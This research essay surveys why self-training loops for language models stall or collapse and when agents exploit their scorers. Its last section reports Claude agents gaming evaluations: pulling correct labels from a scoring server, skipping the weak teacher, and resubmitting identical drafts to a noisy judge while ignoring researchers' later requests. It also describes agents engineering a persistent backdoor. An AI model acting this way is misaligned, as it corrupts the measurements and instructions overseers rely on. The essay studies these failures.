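When a model writes the answer key and a copy of the model takes the test, both will often make the same mistake. The mistake then matches the answer key, so training reinforces it.

The damage depends on how often their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. It applies equally to true-or-false questions. If the models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ:

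both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the author and the learner are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions. The learner scores a point whenever its answer matches the author's key, which happens when both are right or both are wrong.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Learner's test score | Learner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 80% |
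| 0.8 | 16.8% | 93.6% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

When the errors are independent, the test scores the learner too low, because the learner loses points whenever it is right and the key is wrong. Training on the key moves the learner down the table, because it learns to reproduce the author's mistakes. Its score can rise from 68 to 100 per cent without any change in accuracy.

Having a different model write the tests helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came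 from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for the others tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrate stronger ones. A strong model trained on tests written by a weaker one could therefore have correct answers marked wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues found that the accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

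Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. Gorbett and colleagues show that counting such contradictions gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error, though the true rate can be far higher. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, they are consistent, so the count can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Training a learner to be consistent therefore removes the contradictions but may leave the errors.

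### When tests and learner adapt to each other

The shared errors above would arise even if the test writer never changed. More problems appear when the test writer and the learner keep adapting to each other. Researchers who followed Hillis in evolving solutions against tests ran into these problems long before anyone tried the approach with language models.

One reason is that test results can stop separating better learners from worse ones, which this literature calls *disengagement*. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrated it with a game adapted from *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001). Every learner and every test is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and whichever has more ones wins. When random mutations were equally likely to produce ones and zeros on both sides, competition drove both populations to 100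 ones. But when mutations favoured the tests, the populations disengaged. Once every learner loses every match, they all have the same score, so selection can't favour the better ones, and mutation alone pulls them towards a much lower number of ones.

The opposite case, in which the learners pass every test, is harder to notice. Their scores stay perfect as they drift, even if their real ability falls. In either case, every learner in the population gets the same score. GRPO has the same weakness when every attempt in a group gets the same score.

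*Over-specialisation* is harder to spot because scores still vary. Suppose a generator finds that the learner handles dates badly and writes only date problems for twenty rounds. The learner becomes excellent at leap years and time zones but gets worse at arithmetic. In *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon describe how a highly refined solution can lose to a trivial opponent that poses a completely different problem. The loop's own tests won't expose such a weakness until the generator happens to return to the neglected topic, but a handful of easy questions from outside would expose it immediately.

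If the generator does return to it, the learner may relearn arithmetic and forget dates. This is *cycling*, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Let each new version of a player train against the version before it, with 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss:

| Version | Always plays | Score against the previous version | Score against a player who chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
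| 1 | rock | – | 0.5 |
| 2 | paper | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | scissors | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | rock | 1 | 0.5 |

Each version beats the previous one and appears to gain half a point, because the previous version would only have drawn against itself. But version 4 is identical to version 1, and Watson and Pollack describe such a population as one that "chases its own tail". After 30 rounds, the loop's recorded gains add up to 15 points, while the player's score against a random opponent hasn't changed.

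Matches against older versions reveal the cycle, because version 3 loses to version 1. Many systems therefore keep an archive of past opponents, as *COvolve* does with its environments. But Miconi and Channon point out that a player can beat its ancestors without being good at the game. They cite experiments by Nolfi and Floreano on complex tasks, in which players trained against an archive were better at beating their own ancestors but lost more often than they won against players trained without one.

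*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) calls cycling the most common outcome of competitive co-evolution. I expect it to be less common in language-model loops that train on maths or code, because the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on who set it. Forgetting can cause cycling on any subject, but without forgetting, cycling requires a game in which every strategy has a counter, such as a contest between attackers and defenders or between a writer and a judge.

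### Too much pressure on an imperfect score

Even a fixed test can become less accurate as training continues, because the learner starts to produce answers unlike the ones the test scored reliably. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this in 2022, using *reward models*, models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They then used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, and optimised a learner's answers against each proxy. They did this with either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together,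 but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fitted the gold score's gain, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the learner's answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets the strength of the decline, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers and 1.18 for the best of 100. It peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, then falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

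Simple noise can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never turn down. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more preference data raised the peak. Penalising the learner for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

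Later work extends this pattern to other kinds of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that searching over prompts, or selecting among finished outputs, can exploit a flawed score without changing any weights.

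The pattern also appears with the rubrics and LLM judges that many current loops use. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against fixed rubrics. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. Claude can also misjudge answers, but a constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Dropping a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 to 18.0 points with random omissions.

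Theory has changed more than the basic curve. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's average accuracy matters much less than its accuracy on the very best answers, where optimisation leads. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the formula. In a simplified model, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

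√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence that the learner is allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Only more data can, and it does so slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The formula fitted experiments over that range well, but log M without the square root fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the diminishing returns are clearer than their exact form.

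### Does a closed system need an outside signal?

In Aouad and colleagues' model, a loop that gets no outside information can't improve, however hard it optimises. The full upper limit on the gain is proportional to √(log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With no comparisons, M is zero and so is the limit. The result assumes a learner that starts with no idea which answers are better, which isn't true of a language model trained on human writing.

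Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion less formally in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They argue that a model that generates its own training data has no internal standard for telling good data from bad, because an answer can be consistent with everything the model has learned and still be false. Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem, since the two can come to reward each other's mistakes. The training loop therefore needs a signal that comes from outside the model, follows from its actions, and is hard to manipulate.

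The researchers chose freeing disk space as the objective. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote and ran code to do this on simulated computer networks. The system kept the records of runs that increased the available space, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. In the line of models trained on all the accumulated data, the share of space freed rose from 2.5 per cent in the first version to 16.9 per cent in the thirteenth. The last version also freed 15.7 per cent on Windows-based systems, compared with 3.6 per cent for the original model, so the skill wasn't limited to the machines it had trained on. Its score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell from 77.6 to 75.6 per cent.

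This design can still reward a proxy, although Dodgson and colleagues say it makes optimising one impossible. Free disk space is a real quantity that the model can't increase just by claiming success, but people chose it as the measure, and it reflects a useful skill only if it doesn't matter what the model deletes. It also doesn't capture how often the model's code fails along the way. By the sixth version, the code never worked at the first attempt, which Dodgson and colleagues interpret as a deliberate way of learning from error messages. Whatever the reason, the selection did nothing to discourage failed attempts, because they weren't penalised as long as the run ended well.

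Loops that learn from a program's output support the main argument, provided the output settles the question. In *Absolute Zero*, Python supplies the answers, and the learner's gains carried over to benchmarks written by people. But Python doesn't determine which programs are worth practising on, so tests can still cover too little. In the coding version of *RLAnything*, a program also produces the verdict, but it runs tests that a model wrote, so the standard of success still comes from inside the loop. If the model misunderstood the problem, running its tests won't correct the mistake.

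The strict version of the argument, that no closed system can improve at all, conflicts with DiagEvo's results. Its learner improved at maths using its own most common answers as the key, although choosing which version to keep still required some known answers. This is possible because a model's most common answer can be right more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and scatters its errors over dozens of other answers. The most common answer in 12 attempts will almost always be right, and training on it can make the model reliably correct. But if the other 60 per cent of attempts all give the same wrong answer, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and training on it will remove the correct answers that the model used to give. Voting alone can't distinguish these cases, and it provides no further training signal once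 the learner gives the same answer every time.

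## When does self-generated training stall or collapse?

As a generator writes harder questions, the learner's most common answers are right less often, and nothing inside the loop reveals the change. Some loops then *stall*, gaining nothing from further rounds. Others *collapse*, and the learner loses what it had gained or ends up worse than when it started. Loops can also stall or collapse because the generator repeats itself or drifts towards tasks that nobody would meet in practice.

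### R-Zero and its fading answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop that receives no questions or answers from people. Two copies of one base model play the two roles. The generator writes maths problems, the learner answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key. If a share p̂ of the ten answers match the key, the generator earns:

generator's reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5| − repetition penalty

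The reward is highest when half the answers agree, falls as more questions in the same batch have similar wording, and can't go below zero. In each round the generator trains for five steps and writes 8,000 problems. The learner then trains for 15 steps on the problems where three to seven of its ten answers matched the key. This filter removes problems with scattered answers, but it also removes those with eight or more matches, where the key is most likely to be right.

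Before training, the learner, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 42.6 on seven maths benchmarks. According to the *R-Zero* project page, practice on problems from an untrained generator raised this to 44.4, while the full loop raised it to 48.1 after one round and 49.1 after three. So 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained came from the first round. Huang and colleagues also tried the loop with one model as both generator and learner, and used Gemini to estimate how many answer keys were correct.

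| Round | Two models: maths average | Two models: correct keys | One model: maths average | One model: correct keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher figures, but they also fell, from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. The single model had worse answer keys in every round and began to decline after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident when it answers its own questions.

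Errors in the keys don't seem to explain the decline on their own, because the two-model learner was still improving in round three, when more than half of the keys were wrong. Huang and colleagues also point to a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which peaked in round one, when 70.6 per cent of its keys were correct. Round two is the fairer comparison, because that is when the model's decline began, with 53.4 per cent of its keys correct. That is still a higher share than the larger model had in round three, when it was improving. There is therefore no single level of accuracy below which training fails, although smaller models may tolerate fewer errors.

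The gains outside maths are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports an improvement of 7.54 points on general reasoning, but that figure averages in the maths score and relies on an early result of 37.4 for the untrained model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the paper's revised tables, the untrained model scores 50.6 on that test, and the average gain on the three general benchmarks is 4.8 points. The maths result holds up better, since training on human-labelled problems scored less than a point higher than self-generated training on the same seven benchmarks.

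### Different questions, same skill

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran the R-Zero loop for five rounds. The 4-billion-parameter learner's maths average fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five, almost exactly where it had started. An 8-billion-parameter learner's average fell less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

One explanation for the decline is repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. Suppose a generator asks how many chickens and rabbits a farm has if there are 20 heads and 56 legs, then asks how many motorcycles and cars are in a garage if there are 20 vehicles and 56 wheels. The wording differs, but both questions reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56. The generator could also repeat the first question in the next round without penalty, because it would be in a different batch.

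To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of new questions equivalent to an old one rose from 71 to 84 per cent. Over the same period, the loop's repetition penalty fell, as it would if the questions were becoming more varied.

R-Diverse changes the penalty in two ways. First, it compares short Python programs that solve the questions instead of the questions' wording. A coding model writes these programs, replacing details such as chickens and cars with plain variables. Second, it keeps a memory of every earlier question that passed the difficulty filter, and penalises a new question for being close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. The learner also gets 30 per cent of its practice from this memory, so that it doesn't forget old skills.

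With these changes the learner kept improving through all five rounds, reaching scores of 52.6 for the smaller model and 56.5 for the larger one. Removing the memory lowered the smaller model's score to 49.6, and going back to comparing the wording lowered it to 50.5. The questions also kept getting harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the learner from round one solved 55 per cent of the first round's questions but only 41 per cent of the fifth's. However, most new questions were still equivalent to an old one, although the share fell from 59 to 53 per cent.

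R-Diverse still takes its answer keys from majority votes, so repetition probably caused much of R-Zero's decline. The experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of repetition and wrong keys, because R-Diverse reuses old questions with their original keys, and in R-Zero earlier keys were right more often than later ones. Replaying these questions therefore adds better answers as well as variety. R-Diverse scored 51.2 without replay, so replay can explain only a small part of the improvement.

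### How far a model gets by judging itself

A self-training loop can stop improving before it has learned all it could, even if it loses no ability. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out from their statements who is which. A program generates puzzles with exactly one solution each, and adding people makes them harder.

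The learner received puzzles without solutions. In the basic method, it wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good if at least 60 per cent of the judgements were "correct", and as bad if at least 60 per cent were "wrong". The learner then trained on pairs of good and bad answers using DPO, a preference-optimisation method. Three more elaborate methods built on this one. In the first, the learner criticised and revised its answers, and each pair consisted of a wrong answer and its corrected version. The second repeated the basic method for three rounds, and the third moved from puzzles with two or three people to puzzles with four or five.

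For comparison, Qi and colleagues used the true solutions to sort the answers. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | Learner judges its answers | True solutions judge them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Revision after criticism | 42.2% | – |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | – |
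| Easier puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The often-quoted gap between 44.8 and 53.3 per cent compares scores that both come after two stages of training. After one stage, the gap is 5.9 points. The order of the four self-judged methods is less certain than the gap, because changing the 60 per cent threshold moved the results by several points. In the second stage with harder puzzles, for example, thresholds from 50 to 80 per cent gave scores between 40.1 and 44.8.

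Repeating the loop brought quickly diminishing returns, with gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points in successive rounds. The gains shrank because training made the learner more likely to give solutions it could already find, but helped it find hardly any new ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 78.0 per cent at least once before training and 78.8 per cent after three rounds.

The limiting factor was the learner's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On 100 answers, half of them right, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model classified 55 correctly, little better than guessing, and 72 after one round of training. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 51 to 57, and its puzzle score rose only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent.

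The exception was Gemma 3 12B with the revision method. Its score rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent after one round with true solutions. Qi and colleagues describe this as reaching 98.5 per cent of the performance with true solutions, but that figure includes the 47.5 points the model scored before training. The model gained 5.3 points, which is 87 per cent of the 6.1-point gain with true solutions.

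They attribute the result to the larger model's greater skill at revising. Revision can also spoil right answers. In 100 first revisions by the 4-billion-parameter model, 27 wrong answers became right and 12 right answers became wrong. The two numbers were close for the smallest model, so it learned little from revising. The near parity may also have arisen because the revision method paired a mistake with its correction, which may be better teaching material than the ordinary pairs of answers used in the run with true solutions. A run that used true solutions to choose among revisions would show how much the learner loses by relying on its own judgement. Qwen2.5-7B did not reach parity. It rose from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent with either the basic or the revision method, and to 30.6 per cent with true solutions.

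### Filtering the tasks or correcting the reward

External information can enter a loop at two points, the choice of tasks the learner practises on and the choice of which answers to reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in a loop much like Absolute Zero, where the only task was predicting a Python program's output.

The *gate* decides which programs enter the training pool. When it is on, a program must run and print the same output twice. When it is off, any program in the right format enters. The learner is rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other answers, 16 in all. The generator gets a larger reward for harder tasks, and it estimates difficulty by comparing the learner's answers with either Python's output or the output the generator claimed.

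Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations on both Python and a tiny 15-operator language whose programs can only produce a single whole number. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Learner's reward | Generator's estimate of difficulty | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Tiny language, gate on | Tiny language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
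| True output | Claimed output | – | 0.6 | – | 58 |
| Agreement | True output | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 18 |
| No training | – | 14 | 14 | 53 | 53 |

On Python, every run without the gate ended close to zero. With the gate, a learner rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one rewarded for true outputs. In the ungated runs that rewarded agreement, within about 200 steps the learner was giving the same answer almost every time and was almost always wrong. A program that prints a set of words in an order that changes from run to run has no correct output to predict, but the learner's 16 attempts can still agree on one. The learner earns full reward for that agreement, which is more than it earns on a sound program that it finds difficult.

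The true-output reward failed on Python for a different reason. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects, so the learner could learn very little from the reward. The tiny language has no such programs, and the true-output reward prevented collapse there without a gate, although the learner didn't improve. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore depends on what kinds of bad task the generator can write.

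The gate still relies on external information, because it runs each program. This guarantees that an answer exists, without revealing it to the learner. R-Zero has no equivalent check that a maths problem makes sense. The success of the agreement reward in these experiments therefore doesn't suggest that a filter based on the learner's own judgments would work as well.

Pu and colleagues also report a *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. With the gate off and the learner rewarded for agreement, the run collapsed faster when the generator used Python's true outputs to estimate difficulty. They attribute this to the generator writing cleaner programs, on which the learner's answers converge more quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the gated runs, which trained only on clean programs and didn't collapse. The results in the tiny language don't clearly support the paradox either, since the run with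 true outputs ended at 38 per cent and the one with claimed outputs at 18. The effect may be specific to two particular runs.

Experiments with a partly open gate give more useful warning signs. Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that the gate should have rejected, using the agreement reward throughout. At a share of 5 per cent, the gap between the learner's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on validation tasks hardly changed (67.4 to 66.8 per cent). Validation accuracy, which measures the skill that the loop was training, was still 65.1 per cent at a share of 20 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent at 40 per cent. This collapse did not show in a broader average that included other kinds of coding task, which was 32.9 per cent at the 40 per cent share, slightly above its starting value of 31.3.

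Even with a strict gate, the loop eventually stopped improving. Progress was fast for about 160 steps, then slower until step 440 while the learner reused old tasks, and then it stopped. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of the generator's proposals qualified for training. Loosening the gate didn't help. Switching from a strict gate to a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps led to 48.1 per cent accuracy at step 500, compared with 68.6 per cent for the strict gate. A leak of the same size from the start had barely reduced accuracy, so either late leaks do more harm or results vary a lot between runs.

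### Bugs that nobody would write

In code repair, running tests reliably shows whether a fix works, but a self-training loop can still teach the wrong skill. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to break programs and then fix them. They started with 900 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and tests from an existing benchmark. The model first acts as a generator, editing the solution so that at least one test fails, and then as a learner, using the broken program and the test output to write a corrected version. The generator earns a point if an intermediate share of four repair attempts succeeds and is penalized if all or none do.

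The loop did what its rewards asked for. Later versions of the generator wrote bugs that a fixed learner found harder, and later versions of the learner fixed more of a fixed generator's bugs. To see whether this carried over, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, which presents the same tasks with bugs from four sources:

- People made one to four small changes to a correct solution, imitating realistic mistakes such as a wrong constant or a missing edge case.
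- People edited a faulty program that GPT-5-mini had written.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed.
- A stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, tried and failed.

The learner's repair rate on this benchmark rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had made or edited. The tests could show that an edit broke the program, but not that a programmer might plausibly have made that edit. The learner was still getting better at fixing the generator's own bugs, so the decline did not appear in the loop's scores.

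The remedy used 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources and only from training tasks. The learner practised on some of these directly. The generator received a small extra reward when its edits were more similar to reference edits than its recent edits had been on average, as measured by a model that turns code changes into lists of numbers. The remedy raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play, and did better overall than training the learner on the same reference bugs with a frozen generator.

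Most of the improvement was on bugs from language models, where the repair rate rose by 11 points and doubled, which implies a rise from about 11 to 22 per cent. On bugs that people had made or edited, the rate rose by 3.4 points, from roughly 48 to 51 per cent. With 127 test tasks, that is about four more repairs per source. The anchor therefore helped least on the bugs where drift had done the most damage. One likely reason for the larger gain on language-model bugs is that the reference bugs included failed attempts at a task, which can be wrong in several places, unlike a correct program with one deliberate fault.

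The comparison also gives anchoring an advantage, because the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test. It shows that a loop can stay close to a target when it has samples of that target, but not that the loop's bugs became realistic in general. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* anchors training differently, by having an agent plant and repair bugs in real software projects. The surrounding code is therefore realistic, but the bugs may not be.

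Choi and colleagues' loop overfits to bugs it wrote, but its tests came from outside the loop. When a model also writes the tests, wrong programs can pass them. The rates that Yin and colleagues measured probably understate how often this happens with usable verifiers, because they include many verifiers that rejected everything.

Self-written tests that accept even a small share of wrong programs can distort training badly. Suppose 40 per cent of a learner's programs are correct, and its tests accept 70 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Then 34 per cent of all its programs pass (28 per cent correct and 6 per cent wrong), so about one passing program in six is wrong. Training reinforces those programs along with the correct ones. If the learner came to make only the kinds of mistake that pass, the pass rate would climb to 88 per cent (28 + 60), while still only 40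 per cent of its programs were correct.

### Which anchor fixes which fault

These remedies work on different faults, and none of the experiments found one that fixes them all.

| Remedy | Wrong or missing answers | Repetition | Unrealistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running each program before admitting it (Pu and colleagues) | Prevented collapse | Not addressed; few new tasks qualified by the end | Not addressed |
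| Remembering old questions and comparing solutions (*R-Diverse*) | Only indirectly, by reusing older keys | Reduced | Not addressed |
| Reference bugs (Choi and colleagues) | Not needed, because the tests came from outside | Not tested separately | Reduced |

A training loop can detect repetition without outside help because it has all its old questions and only needs a good way to compare them. Comparison won't reveal the other two faults, wrong answers and implausible bugs. To detect those, the loop needs a program that can check for them or real examples from the setting where the system will be used.

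A collection of real tasks with reliable answers could in principle help with all three. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small collection of this kind to the R-Zero loop. The generator sees a few human-written examples, and the learner trains on medium-difficulty tasks from both the human and generated collections. But only the human tasks have reliable answers, so the answers to generated tasks can still be wrong. A small collection also covers a narrow range. Choi and colleagues call their reference set small, but it contained as many bugs as there were training tasks.

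It also matters when the outside information arrives. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model in one self-judged stage on easy puzzles, then one stage with true solutions on harder ones. It scored 53.3 per cent, the same as with true solutions in both stages. In the opposite order, the self-judged stage added at most 1.4 points to the 46.6 per cent that the model had already reached. Huang and colleagues similarly found in maths that running R-Zero before training on human-labelled problems beat training on the labelled problems alone by 2.35 points, and also beat mixing the two. If reliable answers are scarce, it therefore seems better to use them at the end than at the start. That only works if the loop stops before it collapses, and R-Zero's smallest learner was already declining in its second round.

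## When does the improver exploit its own scorer?

A loop can overfit or collapse even when every model in it works as intended. Exploiting the scorer is a different problem, in which an agent running the loop raises the score in a way it could recognise as not doing the task. Suppose an agent has to speed up a program and is scored on the running time for one test input. If it tries 100 sensible changes and keeps the fastest version, some of the gain will be luck, which is ordinary overfitting. The agent exploits the scorer if it stores the answer for that input and returns it without calculating anything.

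Unlike a lucky gain, an exploit can keep working on new questions if they have the same flaw. Nobody can calculate in advance how much an agent will gain from an undiscovered flaw.

It is hard to tell whether an agent knew it was exploiting its scorer. The clearest evidence is that it broke an instruction, tried to hide what it did or admitted the exploit in its own notes. Chen and colleagues relied partly on such notes when they confirmed cheating in 2.4 per cent of their agents' proposals. Other studies count every case in which the score rises but the real result doesn't improve, so their figures mix exploits with honest failures.

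### Skipping the teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published an earlier experiment in which automated researchers worked on a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The goal is for the strong model to perform as well as if all the labels had been correct. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

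Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The team measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy with weak labels − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

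Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70 per cent recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents used a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. In the invented example, these scores correspond to accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent.

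The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, so selecting for high test scores probably accounts for part of the 0.97.

The agents also found ways to score well without the teacher. On a maths version of the task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and had the student always choose it. On a coding version, where the student judges whether a program is correct, agents ran the programs and read off the answers. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept whichever scored best on the test set, and repeated the process from there. Agents also extracted the correct labels for a few test questions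 from the scoring server.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits. Neither account gives the number of these entries.

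Running a program is normally an excellent way to judge it, and these agents' accuracy on coding was real. Running the programs counted as exploitation here because the task was to learn from an unreliable teacher, and a method that ignores the teacher doesn't help when there is no better source of answers. Held-out questions couldn't reveal this fault because the shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on test questions that differed from the training data. To find it, somebody had to read the method or try it on a task where the shortcut didn't exist.

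The team therefore ran the main search on chat data, which offered fewer shortcuts, and used maths and coding to test whether the finished methods carried over. The researchers could retune a method's settings for the new data but not add or remove steps. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half that. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It depended on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

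A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat, not 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's own preferences too crudely, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the best method, but the agents' results can't be assumed to hold at production scale.

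### A noisy judge and a saturated metric

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), by the alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes three projects in which groups of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. Agents in the same group could read one another's submissions. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

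One group of agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. LLM judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the judges gave the same text very different scores, in one case 3.0 and 5.75, and they all ended up resubmitting identical work in the hope of a higher score.

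This strategy pays whenever a leaderboard keeps each agent's best result, because every resubmission is another chance of a lucky score.

The Arcadia team asked the agents to try new ideas, changed the weights of the scoring criteria, and gave them a draft a researcher had written independently. The agents responded briefly to each change and then went back to resubmitting. They followed their original instruction to maximise the score rather than the later requests.

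Another group of agents had to plant a *backdoor* in a model, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and make it survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they had nothing more to gain on the leaderboard. They then designed harder tests of their own, used these to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor persist. The team judged the result correct and useful. This suggests that the agents worked on the task's intended goal because they could no longer raise their score.

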